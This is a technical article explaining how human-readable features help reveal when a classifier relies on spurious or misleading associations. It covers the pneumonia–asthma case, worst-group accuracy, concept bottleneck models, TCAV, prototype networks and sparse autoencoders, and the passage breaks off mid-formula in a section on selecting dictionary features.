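# Using human-readable features to check whether a classifier relies on the wrong associations

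## Why readable features can show that a classifier relies on the wrong thing

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers rarely write its rules by hand. They give a learning algorithm many examples, each with the right answer (the label), and the algorithm adjusts the program until its answers agree with the labels. The classifier can learn any pattern in the examples that helps to predict the label, including patterns the developers would reject if they knew of them. A feature is any quantity that the classifier computes from the input and uses. One way to find unwanted patterns is to express the classifier in terms of features that a person can read and name. Someone can then go through the features behind a prediction, object to the ones that should not count, and correct the classifier.

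*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large pneumonia project run by several institutions in the mid-1990s. The goal was to predict which patients would die so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older and simpler method. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor; guessing gives 0.5.) Another method learned if-then rules, which were less accurate but which anyone could read. One rule gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

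Anyone with medical knowledge could see that the rule was backwards, since asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous for a patient who stays at home. But the rule matched the records, because hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent home people who badly needed hospital care.

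The project's members concluded that if the rule learner had found this pattern, the neural networks must have found it too. They knew several ways to fix this in a network, such as retraining it without the asthma column, but they worried about what else the networks might have learned that nobody could see. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The project therefore chose logistic regression over the networks. That model had learned the same pattern, but as a single weight on asthma, which a person could change from negative to positive or set to zero.

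Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs for each. Their new model adds a baseline to a risk score for each input and for each of ten pairs of inputs, then converts the total into a probability of death. A person can plot each contribution separately. Being under 50 lowers the total by about 0.27, and being 86 raises it by 0.35. Asthma again wrongly lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the earlier project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, earlier or more aggressive care, and recommended further investigation before anyone edited those two terms.

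An accuracy test could not have revealed the asthma fault. The test patients came from the same records as the training patients, and in both groups hospitals had given patients with asthma intensive care, so a model that treated asthma as protective gained accuracy. Even with this fault, the readable model had the highest AUC of the five methods in the 2015 comparison, 0.857 against 0.843 for logistic regression. Caruana (2017) later argued in a talk that a model built on data from a million patients, with a test AUC of 0.95, is not safe to use until a human expert has understood it and can edit it.

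### How a network comes to use a spurious correlation

The inputs of the pneumonia model were columns in a table, and they had names from the start. A neural network that classifies images begins with pixels and computes its own features in a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer before into new ones. The full set of feature values that a network computes for one input at a given layer is its representation of that input. The last layer, or decision layer, is usually linear. If the representation that reaches it consists of the values h₁ to hₙ, the score for class c is

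score(c) = b(c) + w₁(c)·h₁ + w₂(c)·h₂ + … + wₙ(c)·hₙ

where the weights w and the constant b are numbers that training has set. The network predicts the class with the highest score. This is the same kind of sum as in the pneumonia model, except that nobody has given h₁ to hₙ a name.

Training adjusts the weights in every layer to reduce the average error over the training examples. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out that this objective does not depend on whether a pattern is relevant to the task. A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the label that holds in the training data, even though the cue is not part of what makes the label true. For example, waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, and a hospital that treats the sickest patients may put its own tag on every X-ray, so the tag predicts illness.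 If a cue is easier to learn than the real evidence, training tends to favour it because it reduces the average error sooner.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Shah and colleagues showed how strong this tendency can be. They joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph in every image. One class always had a zero and a car, and the other a one and a truck, so either half was enough to classify every image perfectly. They trained a variety of networks, including larger ones, ensembles and networks with extra safeguards against overfitting. All of them relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph had no effect on their predictions.

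*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) shows why in a simple mathematical case, a two-layer network whose inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. The true label depends on whether the first two entries differ, a rule that no weighted sum of the entries can express. The third entry is a cue that matches the label in all but a small fraction λ of the examples. Early in training, the weight on the cue grows exponentially. Once the cue alone classifies most examples by a wide margin, those examples produce little further error, learning slows, and the feature for the true rule stays small. When λ shrinks quickly enough as the strings get longer, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the cue agrees with the label and to 0% where the two conflict, even with as many examples as the network would need to learn the true rule if the cue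 were absent. When λ stays constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule in a separate part of the network but also keeps the cue. The proof covers only this small network and its artificial data, but *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) reports the same order of events in a different setting, where the spurious part of the score settles much faster than the part based on real evidence.

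*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of how much data a learner needs before it stops relying on an easy cue. In this theory, a learner picks the model with the lowest total of L + N·D, where L is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N is the number of training examples, and D is the number of extra bits per label wasted by the model's imperfect predictions. Suppose a rule that classifies birds by background alone takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.30 bits per label, while a rule that uses the bird's anatomy takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.05. The background rule has the lower total until there are 3,600 examples, when the 0.25 bits saved per label make up for the anatomy rule's 900 extra bits of description. If the background almost never misleads in the training data, the two rules waste nearly the same number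 of bits per label, and the learner may need more examples than are available before it switches. Marty and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits, where colour was the easy cue, and found that the networks moved from one solution to the next in the order the theory predicts. The theory also implies that, with still more data, a learner can abandon the sound rule for a complicated one that uses cues specific to the places where people collected the data, and that fails elsewhere.

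A classifier does not always learn a shortcut. Whether it does depends partly on the strength of the cue and on the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares plain gradient descent with a newer optimiser, Muon, on digit images that contain a spurious pixel. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, and Muon did better when it was bright. Developers can seldom tell in advance which of these cases a real dataset resembles.

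### Which associations count as wrong

The asthma pattern doesn't fit the definition of a spurious correlation well. Asthma really did lead to better survival, because patients with asthma received intensive care, and the pattern would have held in new records from the same hospitals. It was misleading only because the decision was whether to give that care. The broader term "problematic association" covers any link that the classifier uses but should not, whether it is a spurious correlation, a stand-in for a protected attribute such as gender, or a true link that misleads the decision at hand.

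Researchers use "spurious" loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers. In statistics the word describes a relationship that is not causal, but only 12 of the papers relied on that meaning. Far more called a correlation spurious because it would not hold on new data (126 papers) or because it was irrelevant to the task (104). Others objected that it was harmful (80) or that a human would not use it (53), and a paper could give more than one reason. These reasons can conflict. Online abuse targets some minorities more than other people, so mentions of those groups are a stable sign of abusive text, but a filter that uses this sign will also penalise harmless posts in which members of those groups describe themselves. Whether the filter should use it depends on what people want the filter to do, which statistics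 cannot settle.

### What accuracy scores hide

In an invented example, a classifier sorts 1,000 chest X-rays into pneumonia and no pneumonia, and most of the pneumonia images carry one hospital's tag. The tag and diagnosis agree in 950 images, and the classifier gets 98% of these right (931). They conflict in the other 50, because a healthy patient has the tag or a sick one lacks it, and the classifier gets 20% of these right (10). Its average accuracy is therefore 94.1%. A second classifier that ignored the tag and got 92% of both kinds of image right would score lower, so a developer who chose by average accuracy would pick the one that relies on the tag. At a hospital where the tag and diagnosis conflicted in half the images, that classifier's accuracy would fall to 59%.

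The usual remedy is to score each group separately. A group is a combination of label and cue, such as waterbirds on land, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. In the example, worst-group accuracy is 20% if we assume that the classifier is equally accurate on the sick and the healthy patients among the 50. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) measured it for networks they had trained in the standard way on three datasets: photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds, celebrity faces, and pairs of sentences that agree, contradict each other or do neither.

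| Dataset | Label | Cue | Smallest training group | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Water or land bird | Background | 56 of 4,795 (waterbirds on land) | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 1,387 of 162,770 (blond men) | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 1,521 of 206,175 (agreement with a negation) | 82.5% | 65.7% |

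On the training examples the same networks were at least 99.9% correct in every group, so the training scores held no warning either.

Some researchers use the gap between average and worst-group accuracy to measure how much a classifier relies on spurious correlations, as in *Spuriousness-Aware Meta-Learning for Learning Robust Classifiers* (2024). This gap is indirect evidence, since a network may do badly on waterbirds on land partly because it has only 56 examples to learn from. A harsher test is to change the cue itself. In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) generated images of four dog breeds and trained networks on data in which each breed mostly appeared in its own setting, or in which pairs of breeds shared pairs of settings. They then tested the networks with the settings switched, so that bulldogs, which had appeared in the desert during training, were shown on the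 dirt backgrounds that had gone with labradors. A standard network's accuracy ranged from 47% to 73% across six versions of the test, compared with 25% for guessing.

All these measurements require someone to suspect the cue already. Sagawa and colleagues could form their groups because they already knew about the backgrounds and the negation words. Nobody in the pneumonia project thought to check asthma until the rule appeared in print. Even a separate score for asthma patients would have helped little, because the records showed how they fared in intensive care and contained almost no information about how they would have fared at home.

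### The argument in four premises

Readable features promise to supply the suspicion that accuracy scores require. The argument for them rests on four premises:

1. The prediction breaks down into contributions from features.
2. Each feature has a meaning that people can verify.
3. People can judge whether something with that meaning should count.
4. Changing the feature changes the prediction.

If all four premises hold, a good reason to object to a feature is also a reason to object to the predictions that depend on it, and removing the feature removes the fault. The asthma term met the premises unusually well because it was a single yes-or-no input in a sum. Each premise can fail, with different consequences.

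Without a breakdown into features, a reviewer has nothing to inspect, which was the problem with the neural networks of the 1990s. A partial breakdown is risky because the fault may be in the part it leaves out. Even a complete breakdown can be too long to read. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmission with more than 4,000 terms, and they showed the six largest contributions for each of three patients rather than trying to read the whole model. The contributions also depend on one another. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing an input and retraining would change the plots for the remaining inputs. A cue shared by several correlated inputs may therefore appear as several small terms, none of which looks alarming.

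If a feature's meaning is wrong or unclear, the reviewer judges its label instead of the feature itself. A feature named "lung texture" that actually responds to the hospital tag would pass review. Even good names can confuse people. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes work with child-welfare staff who had a risk score from a linear model, one of the simplest types of model. Most of the staff's confusion and distrust came from the features, including one that read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". *Semantic match* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2023) argues that columns in a medical table avoid this problem, since anyone with training knows what systolic blood pressure is, but the pneumonia data suggest some caution. The heart rate column held a zero for 91% of the patients, meaning that staff had not measured the heart rate or had assumed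 it to be normal. The column therefore reflected what staff did as well as patients' heart rates, and Caruana and colleagues found this out only because the plot had such a strange shape.

Reviewers cannot judge whether a classifier relies on the wrong features when nobody knows which features should count. The pneumonia model's risk score jumps at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggested explanations, such as retirement and a change of health insurance for the first jump, or different treatment of the very old for the second, but could not tell whether either jump was real. Bell and Wang observe that when developers want a classifier to outperform people, requiring it to use only the cues a human would use works against that goal. A reviewer who removes every unfamiliar feature may discard real evidence. Reviewers can also overlook a fault even when the feature's meaning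 is clear and the fault is obvious, so researchers have run trials of whether people catch such faults in practice.

The last premise concerns what a classifier uses, which can differ from what it contains. In an additive model, the premise holds by construction, because deleting the asthma term shifts the score of every patient with asthma by exactly the size of that term. It may fail in a neural network, where a pattern in the representation can track the hospital tag while the decision layer gives that pattern almost no weight. The claim that the classifier relies on the pattern is then false, and removing the pattern will barely change the predictions. Even when the premise holds, it describes only the feature's effect on the prediction. Asthma lowered the predicted risk, but it did not protect patients.

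### Why heat maps are not enough

Heat maps are an older and more popular way to look for wrong associations in image classifiers. They colour each part of an image by how much it contributed to the prediction, and sometimes that is enough. Bell and Wang describe a 2018 study in which Zech and colleagues used heat maps to examine a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from three American hospitals. The maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the field of view, in a slightly different position at each hospital. The token was in a corner, far from any evidence of disease, so its location alone showed that the network was relying on the wrong thing.

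Most wrong associations involve the same part of an image as the right ones. Cinà and colleagues reproduce an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a classifier had labelled a photograph of a dog "Siberian husky". The heat map reasonably covered the animal's snout and paw, but the heat map for the label "transverse flute" on the same photograph was almost identical. Such a map shows which pixels mattered but not what the network computed from them, and viewers assume that the network used whatever they see there themselves. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) gives a more practical example. Its heat maps for photographs of celebrities were so similar that they could not show whether a network had learned to recognise a beard, lipstick or a suit. A reviewer needs to know this in an application where lipstick should not count but a beard may. Heat maps also missed some cues entirely,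 such as the grass that contributed to the class "golf ball". *Show and Tell* (2025) presents a classifier that produces both spatial explanations, which "show where", and explanations in terms of concepts (properties that people can recognise and describe), which "tell what".

Cinà and colleagues attribute the weakness of heat maps to the inputs they highlight. A blood pressure of 180 means something by itself, but the brightness of one pixel doesn't, because only a pattern across many pixels can look like a dog's head or a metal token. A reviewer therefore has no basis for objecting to an image classifier's use of a particular pixel, and any readable features have to come from further inside the network or from a network trained to compute them.

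## Ways to get features that people can name

Developers can build a classifier to compute features that people recognise, or they can search the representation of an already trained classifier for such features. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of these methods, groups them by this distinction and by where the concepts come from. People can list concepts beforehand, or an algorithm can propose features for people to name afterwards. An algorithm may help reveal a wrong association by proposing a cue that nobody thought to list, such as a hospital tag, but it may also propose many features that nobody can name.

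### Training a classifier on labelled concepts

A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of concepts from the input and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to turn an ordinary network into one. They resize one layer so that it holds exactly as many values as there are concepts, and they add a term to the training objective that pushes each value towards the annotation for one concept. The network up to that layer is the concept predictor g, and the rest is the label predictor f, so the prediction for an input x is

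ŷ = f(g(x))

When f is linear, it is a decision layer whose inputs have names, such as "bone spurs" or "red wings".

Each training example needs the input x, the true values c₁ to cₖ of the k concepts, and the label y. If L_Y is the error on the label and L_C the error on one concept, there are three ways to train the model:

- **Independent training** fits g to the concept annotations and, separately, fits f to predict the label from the true concept values.
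- **Sequential training** fits g first and then fits f on the concept scores that g produces.
- **Joint training** fits both at once, by minimising the following sum over all training examples:

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · [L_C(g₁(x), c₁) + … + L_C(gₖ(x), cₖ)]

The weight λ sets how much the concepts count relative to the label. With λ near zero the model becomes an ordinary network, and with a very large λ the training amounts to sequential training. The training loss sums the concept errors, so even a small λ can matter. Koh and colleagues used 0.01 on a task with 112 concepts, which gives the concepts a combined weight of 1.12 against 1 for the label.

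Independent training keeps f closest to what the annotators meant, because f learns from their annotations. However, f is then applied to g's imperfect predictions, which it was not trained on, and *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) gives this mismatch as the reason independent training tends to perform worse. Sequential training removes the mismatch. Joint training also lets the label error change the concepts, which helps accuracy but can distort what the concept scores mean. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint model on knee X-rays with λ at 0.01, the scores drifted so far from the annotations that replacing them with the true values slightly increased the error.

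Koh and colleagues compared the schemes on two tasks. In one, a model graded the severity of arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. In the other, a model identified which of 200 bird species appeared in each of 11,788 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

| Model | Knee X-rays: typical error in grade (RMSE) | Birds: share misclassified |
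|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce performance on the X-rays, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the standard network. On the birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. One likely reason is that radiologists assign the arthritis grade by assessing these same concepts, so the ten scores contain most of what determines the label, while no such rule connects the 112 attributes to the 200 species.

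Koh and colleagues also worked out a simple case in which a bottleneck should help. Suppose the input has d normally distributed entries, the k concepts are noisy linear functions of the input, and the label is a noisy linear function of the concepts. As the training set grows, the error of an independent bottleneck above the unavoidable minimum, divided by the same quantity for a standard model, is at most

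(k/d · σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where σ_C² and σ_Y² are the variances of the noise in the concepts and in the label. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs, label noise of 1 and concept noise of 0.1, the bound is 0.1, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the excess error. If the two noise levels are swapped, the bound rises to 0.91 and the advantage nearly disappears. A short list of concepts that annotators can judge reliably is therefore the favourable case.

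Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters* that labelling data with such a list of m concepts multiplies the annotation work by m. Few datasets have these labels, and 72 of the 123 papers that Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed used the same collection of bird photographs. Even those labels are rough. Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote, so if more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled as having black wings. A concept predictor can get such a label right by recognising a crow, whatever its wings look like in the photograph.

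An incomplete list of concepts also lowers accuracy, though this effect is hard to separate from other problems in real datasets. To isolate it, Skirzyński and colleagues generated pictures of two types of fictional robot, with a known rule linking body parts to type. A standard network reached 88% accuracy. A bottleneck given the seven concepts in the rule reached 84.5%, mainly because it could not detect some of them, such as whether the robot had knees. A bottleneck given the twelve concepts that annotators would have listed from the training pictures reached 77.6%. Those pictures showed six of the ten kinds of foot, and 40% of the test robots had one of the other four, so every foot concept on the list was false for them. Even after a perfect annotator corrected every concept score, this model stayed about two points behind the standard network.

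The same researchers got the opposite result on a task where the concepts fully determine the label. Their models judged whether Sudoku boards were valid and could pass uncertain boards to a person, but had to be 99% accurate on the rest. A bottleneck with 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, handled 79.8% of the boards by itself, compared with 2.6% for a standard network.

A bottleneck can also protect against a spurious correlation. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background, such as a forest path, and switched the backgrounds in the test photographs. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, while the bottlenecks misclassified between 48.2% and 49.6%. Several species share each concept, so the concepts were less closely tied to any one background than the species were. They caution that an arbitrary list of concepts would not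 have this effect. Their list also left out the backgrounds, so a reviewer reading the weights would have found nothing about forest paths, even if the model still relied on them through its concept scores. To check a bottleneck for a suspect cue, someone has to add the cue to the list and label the images for it.

### Looking for a listed concept in an existing network

A team that wants to check a classifier already in use cannot retrain it as a bottleneck, because that would produce a different classifier with different faults. Kim and colleagues introduced a method for this situation in 2018. It finds a direction in the network's representation that corresponds to a concept, known as a concept activation vector, in four steps:

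1. Collect some examples that show the concept, such as photographs of striped things, and some that do not. They need not come from the classifier's training data.
2. Run them through the network and record the representation h of each one at a chosen layer.
3. Fit a linear separator, that is, a vector v and a constant b such that v·h + b is positive for the examples with the concept and negative for the others.
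4. Keep v. It is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups and points towards the side with the concept.

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, did this with a support vector machine, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. They needed only 50 pairs of images per concept. They then used (h·v)/‖v‖² to measure how strongly a new input shows the concept. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) lists a simpler construction, the difference between the average representations of the two groups, scaled to length 1.

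Even 50 pairs may be hard to find for an unusual concept. In *Discover and Cure*, Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) instead generated pictures of each concept with a text-to-image model, and used images of the other concepts in their collection as the examples without it. This makes it easy to test a long list of suspected concepts, but a generated picture of a bed will usually show a bedroom too, so the direction named "bed" may also represent bedrooms.

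A concept activation vector shows only what the representation contains. To test whether the classifier uses the concept, Kim and colleagues took directional derivatives, in a procedure called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). Let F_c be the part of the network that turns the representation at the chosen layer into the score for class c. The sensitivity of the score to the concept, for one input, is

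S_c(x) = ∇F_c(h) · v

This is the rate at which the class score changes as the representation moves a little way in the direction of the concept. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which the rate is positive:

TCAV = (number of inputs of class c with S_c(x) > 0) / (number of inputs of class c)

If moving towards "water" raised the waterbird score for 180 out of 200 photographs of waterbirds, the TCAV score would be 0.9, and a reviewer would have reason to suspect that the classifier relies on the background. Kim and colleagues also fitted separators to random sets of images and discarded any concept whose scores did not differ reliably from those from the random sets.

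The TCAV score counts only the sign of each derivative, so a concept that raises the class score by a negligible amount in every photograph gets the maximum of 1. If only a linear decision layer follows the chosen layer, the gradient is the same weight vector w(c) for every input, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. Intermediate values appear only at earlier layers, where the effect of a direction depends on the rest of the input.

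This method does not reduce accuracy, because it leaves the classifier unchanged. However, a network trained without concepts may not represent them cleanly. Koh and colleagues fitted linear separators to the standard networks in their comparison and got 9.3% of the bird concepts wrong, against 3.4% for a sequential bottleneck. On the knee X-rays, the typical error was 0.68, against 0.53. They concluded that developers who know which concepts practitioners would use should train the network on them from the start. *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (2022) objects that, with methods of this kind, nothing guarantees the network uses the concepts someone chose to look for. But when checking for wrong associations, it is also useful to find that the network does not use a concept, provided that the separator works well enough to trust the result.

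### Adding a bottleneck to a trained network

Scores on concept activation vectors can also be the inputs to a new decision layer. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used the last representation of a trained network to score each image on every concept vector, then trained a sparse linear layer (one with few non-zero weights) to predict the label from those scores. On the bird photographs, an ordinary concept bottleneck needed 20 times as many annotations to reach similar accuracy. The concept examples can come from another dataset, so the method can be used for tasks whose own images have no concept labels.

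| Task | Measure | Original network | Named concepts only | Named concepts plus residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object, 170 concepts) | Accuracy | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| Birds (200 species, 112 concepts) | Accuracy | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| Skin lesions, HAM10000 (8 concepts) | AUC | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Skin lesions, ISIC (same 8 concepts) | AUC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

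A classifier using eight concepts that dermatologists use, such as a blue-whitish veil, nearly matched the original network on the first skin dataset. On the second, its AUC was 0.085 lower, a substantial loss, though Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe this result as a match too. Performance fell most on CIFAR-100, where they suspect that 170 general concepts were too few to tell similar classes apart.

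Their remedy, shown in the last column, is to freeze the trained concept layer and add a second linear layer that takes the whole representation as input and corrects the remaining errors. This residual layer recovers most of the lost accuracy because it can use anything in the representation, including a hospital tag. As a result, the named weights no longer account for the whole prediction.

These bottlenecks are also limited as a check on an existing classifier, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained the new decision layer on the true labels rather than on the original network's answers. Its weights therefore describe a second classifier that shares the original's representation. If the new layer gives "water" a large weight for waterbirds, the representation carries information about water that predicts the label, but the original decision layer may have used that information more,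 less or not at all.

### Replacing hand labels with an image-text model

Image-text models remove the need for example images. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions, converts images and text into vectors in a shared space, where an image lies close to text that describes it. The vector for the word "stripes" can therefore serve as the concept vector for stripes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took their concepts from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts such as "a cat has whiskers". With 527 of these concepts, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.520 to 0.600. This method works only when the classifier is built on CLIP's image representation, and the researchers found that CLIP handled specialised concepts such as blue-whitish veils less reliably.

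In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to any network. They prompted GPT-3, a language model, to list the most important features for recognising each class, the things most often seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They then deleted concepts that were longer than 30 characters, too similar to a class name or another concept, or absent from the training images according to CLIP.

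Next, they taught the network to compute the remaining concepts. For each concept, CLIP scores all N training images, which gives a list p of N numbers. A new linear layer on top of the trained network produces its own list q for the same images. Training adjusts the layer to make the two lists agree, according to the similarity

sim(q, p) = (q̄³ · p̄³) / (‖q̄³‖ ‖p̄³‖)

where the bar means that the list has been shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the cube applies to each entry. Cubing turns a value of 2 into 8 and a value of 0.5 into 0.125, so agreement on the images that show the concept most strongly counts for most. The researchers dropped any concept whose similarity on validation images stayed below 0.45, and trained a sparse decision layer on the rest.

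The result was the first concept bottleneck for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. It used 4,505 concepts and reached 71.95% accuracy, against 76.13% for the original network. Making the original decision layer sparse, without naming any features, reduced accuracy to 74.35%, so the named concepts account for a little over half of the loss. On four other datasets, the bottleneck reduced accuracy by 2.4 to 5.0 points. Training took at most 20 hours on one graphics processor, and no one had to label concepts by hand.

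Asking a language model what is commonly seen around a class helps find wrong associations. For a duck, the answer will probably include water, so a likely spurious cue can enter the list of features even if no one suspected it. But a model given only the class names cannot suggest a cue specific to one dataset, such as the tag one hospital puts on its X-rays.

The weak point of these bottlenecks is the quality of their automatic labels. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) found that these labels could differ considerably from expert annotations, even when experts had written the concept descriptions. In Skirzyński and colleagues' test with their robots, a label-free bottleneck with twelve concepts labelled by CLIP was 71.9% accurate, compared with 77.6% for an ordinary bottleneck with the same concepts labelled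 by a person. Some newer designs try to get better labels. One that Debole and colleagues tested uses an object detector, which marks where it found each concept in the image, so developers can filter out weak detections.

Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, do not use a predefined list of concepts. A multimodal model writes several captions for each image, software removes the class names and related terms, and a text classifier predicts the label from the captions alone. To find the concepts the classifier uses, they delete phrases from a caption and measure how much the score for the correct class drops. This could identify a phrase about open water, for example, without anyone having listed it. But the system is a new classifier that never receives the image, so it cannot show what an existing image classifier uses, and it can find only cues that the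 captions mention.

### Learning image patches as prototypes

Networks can also learn recognisable features without words. ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, classifies an image by comparing its parts with parts of training images. The early layers turn an image into a small grid of vectors, each of which describes one region. The network also learns a set of prototypes, vectors of the same kind that each belong to one class. For each prototype p, it finds the region whose vector z is closest to p and computes a similarity

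log((‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε))

where ε is a small constant that keeps the value finite. The similarity is large when the region nearly matches the prototype and falls towards zero as the distance grows. A linear decision layer adds up the similarities for each class.

During training, extra terms in the objective pull each class's image regions towards that class's prototypes and push them away from those of other classes. The procedure then replaces each prototype with the nearest region from a training image of its class. Each feature therefore corresponds to a real image patch, so a reviewer can see, for example, that the network classified a bird as a cardinal because its head resembled the head in a particular training photograph.

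Prototype networks need only class labels for training, and a prototype can show a cue that nobody listed. If a waterbird prototype is a patch of waves, the reviewer can see the fault at once. On cropped photographs of the 200 bird species, Chen and colleagues' prototype networks were at most about 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design. However, developers must train a model to use prototypes, so this method cannot show what an existing classifier relies on. As with a heat map, the reviewer must also guess what the network matched in a patch, such as the cardinal's colour, crest or outline.

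### Splitting a representation with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder can bring up unlisted features in a network that already exists. It is a second, much smaller network that learns to rewrite each representation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. For a representation h, the encoder computes an activation for every item in the dictionary, and the decoder rebuilds the representation from them:

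z = φ(W_e·h + b_e)

ĥ = z₁·d₁ + z₂·d₂ + … + z_M·d_M + b_d

Here φ is a function that sets negative values to zero, and each dⱼ is a learned direction in the representation. The standard training objective is

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (|z₁| + … + |z_M|)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second keeps most activations at zero. Without the second term, the decoder could rebuild each representation from hundreds of items that mean nothing separately. With it, an item is useful only if it represents a pattern that recurs across many inputs, which people are more likely to recognise.

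In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 909,873 CT and MRI images. They used two existing networks, BiomedParse (trained on medical images) and DINOv3 (a general-purpose model). Each BiomedParse representation has 1,536 values, and the largest dictionaries had 8,192 items. Instead of using a penalty, they kept only the strongest activations, up to a set average number per image. They also required the first 128 items, the first 512 and the first 2,048 each to rebuild the representation as well as possible without the remaining items. The early items therefore captured broad properties, and the later ones captured details such as single organs.

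The features are at first only numbered. To name one, Wesp and colleagues took the 20 images that activated it most strongly and kept the five that differed most from one another. They gave these to a vision-language model, along with information such as the type of scan and the patient's age and sex, and asked for a description. The names covered the type of scan, the viewing plane, the anatomy and the patient's demographics. A reviewer might want to keep features for age or sex out of a diagnosis, and nobody had asked the network to represent either. However, because the vision-language model received the patients' details, a name that mentions age shows that the strongest images came from patients of similar age, but may not show that the feature responds to age.

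Using an autoencoder to inspect an existing classifier doesn't change the classifier's accuracy, but replacing the original representation with sparse features loses some information. Across a set of anatomical classification tasks, the original representations reached an AUC of 0.907 for BiomedParse and 0.912 for DINOv3. The best sparse versions kept 90.2% and 93.0% of those scores, and ten features alone kept 87.8% and 82.4%. These percentages overstate how much performance is kept, because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. Wesp and colleagues also tested a copy of BiomedParse with random, untrained weights. Its sparse features reached an AUC of 0.606 to 0.651, or about 70% of the trained network's score.

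Good reconstruction also doesn't prove that features are meaningful. The autoencoders explained 59% to 92% of the variation in the untrained network's representations, a range that overlaps with the results for both trained networks.

A short calculation connects the dictionary to a classifier with a linear decision layer. If e is the error h − ĥ, then substituting for h in the formula for the class score gives

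score(c) = constant + z₁·(w(c)·d₁) + … + z_M·(w(c)·d_M) + w(c)·e

Each feature contributes its activation times a fixed number, which is how strongly the class weights point along the feature's direction. If a feature for a metal token has activation 0.8 on an X-ray and the fixed number for pneumonia is 1.5, the token adds 1.2 to the pneumonia score. The last term doesn't come from any feature, so a cue that the dictionary misses can still affect the prediction through that term.

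### Choosing a few features from a large dictionary

Nobody can review thousands of features one by one. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, start from a sparse autoencoder and keep only the features needed to imitate a given classifier, which they call the teacher. In each round they predict the teacher's outputs from the features chosen so far, using least squares, and store the errors in a matrix R. If aⱼ is the list of activations of candidate feature j on all the training inputs, the candidate's score is

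sⱼ = ‖aⱼᵀR‖ / ‖aⱼ‖

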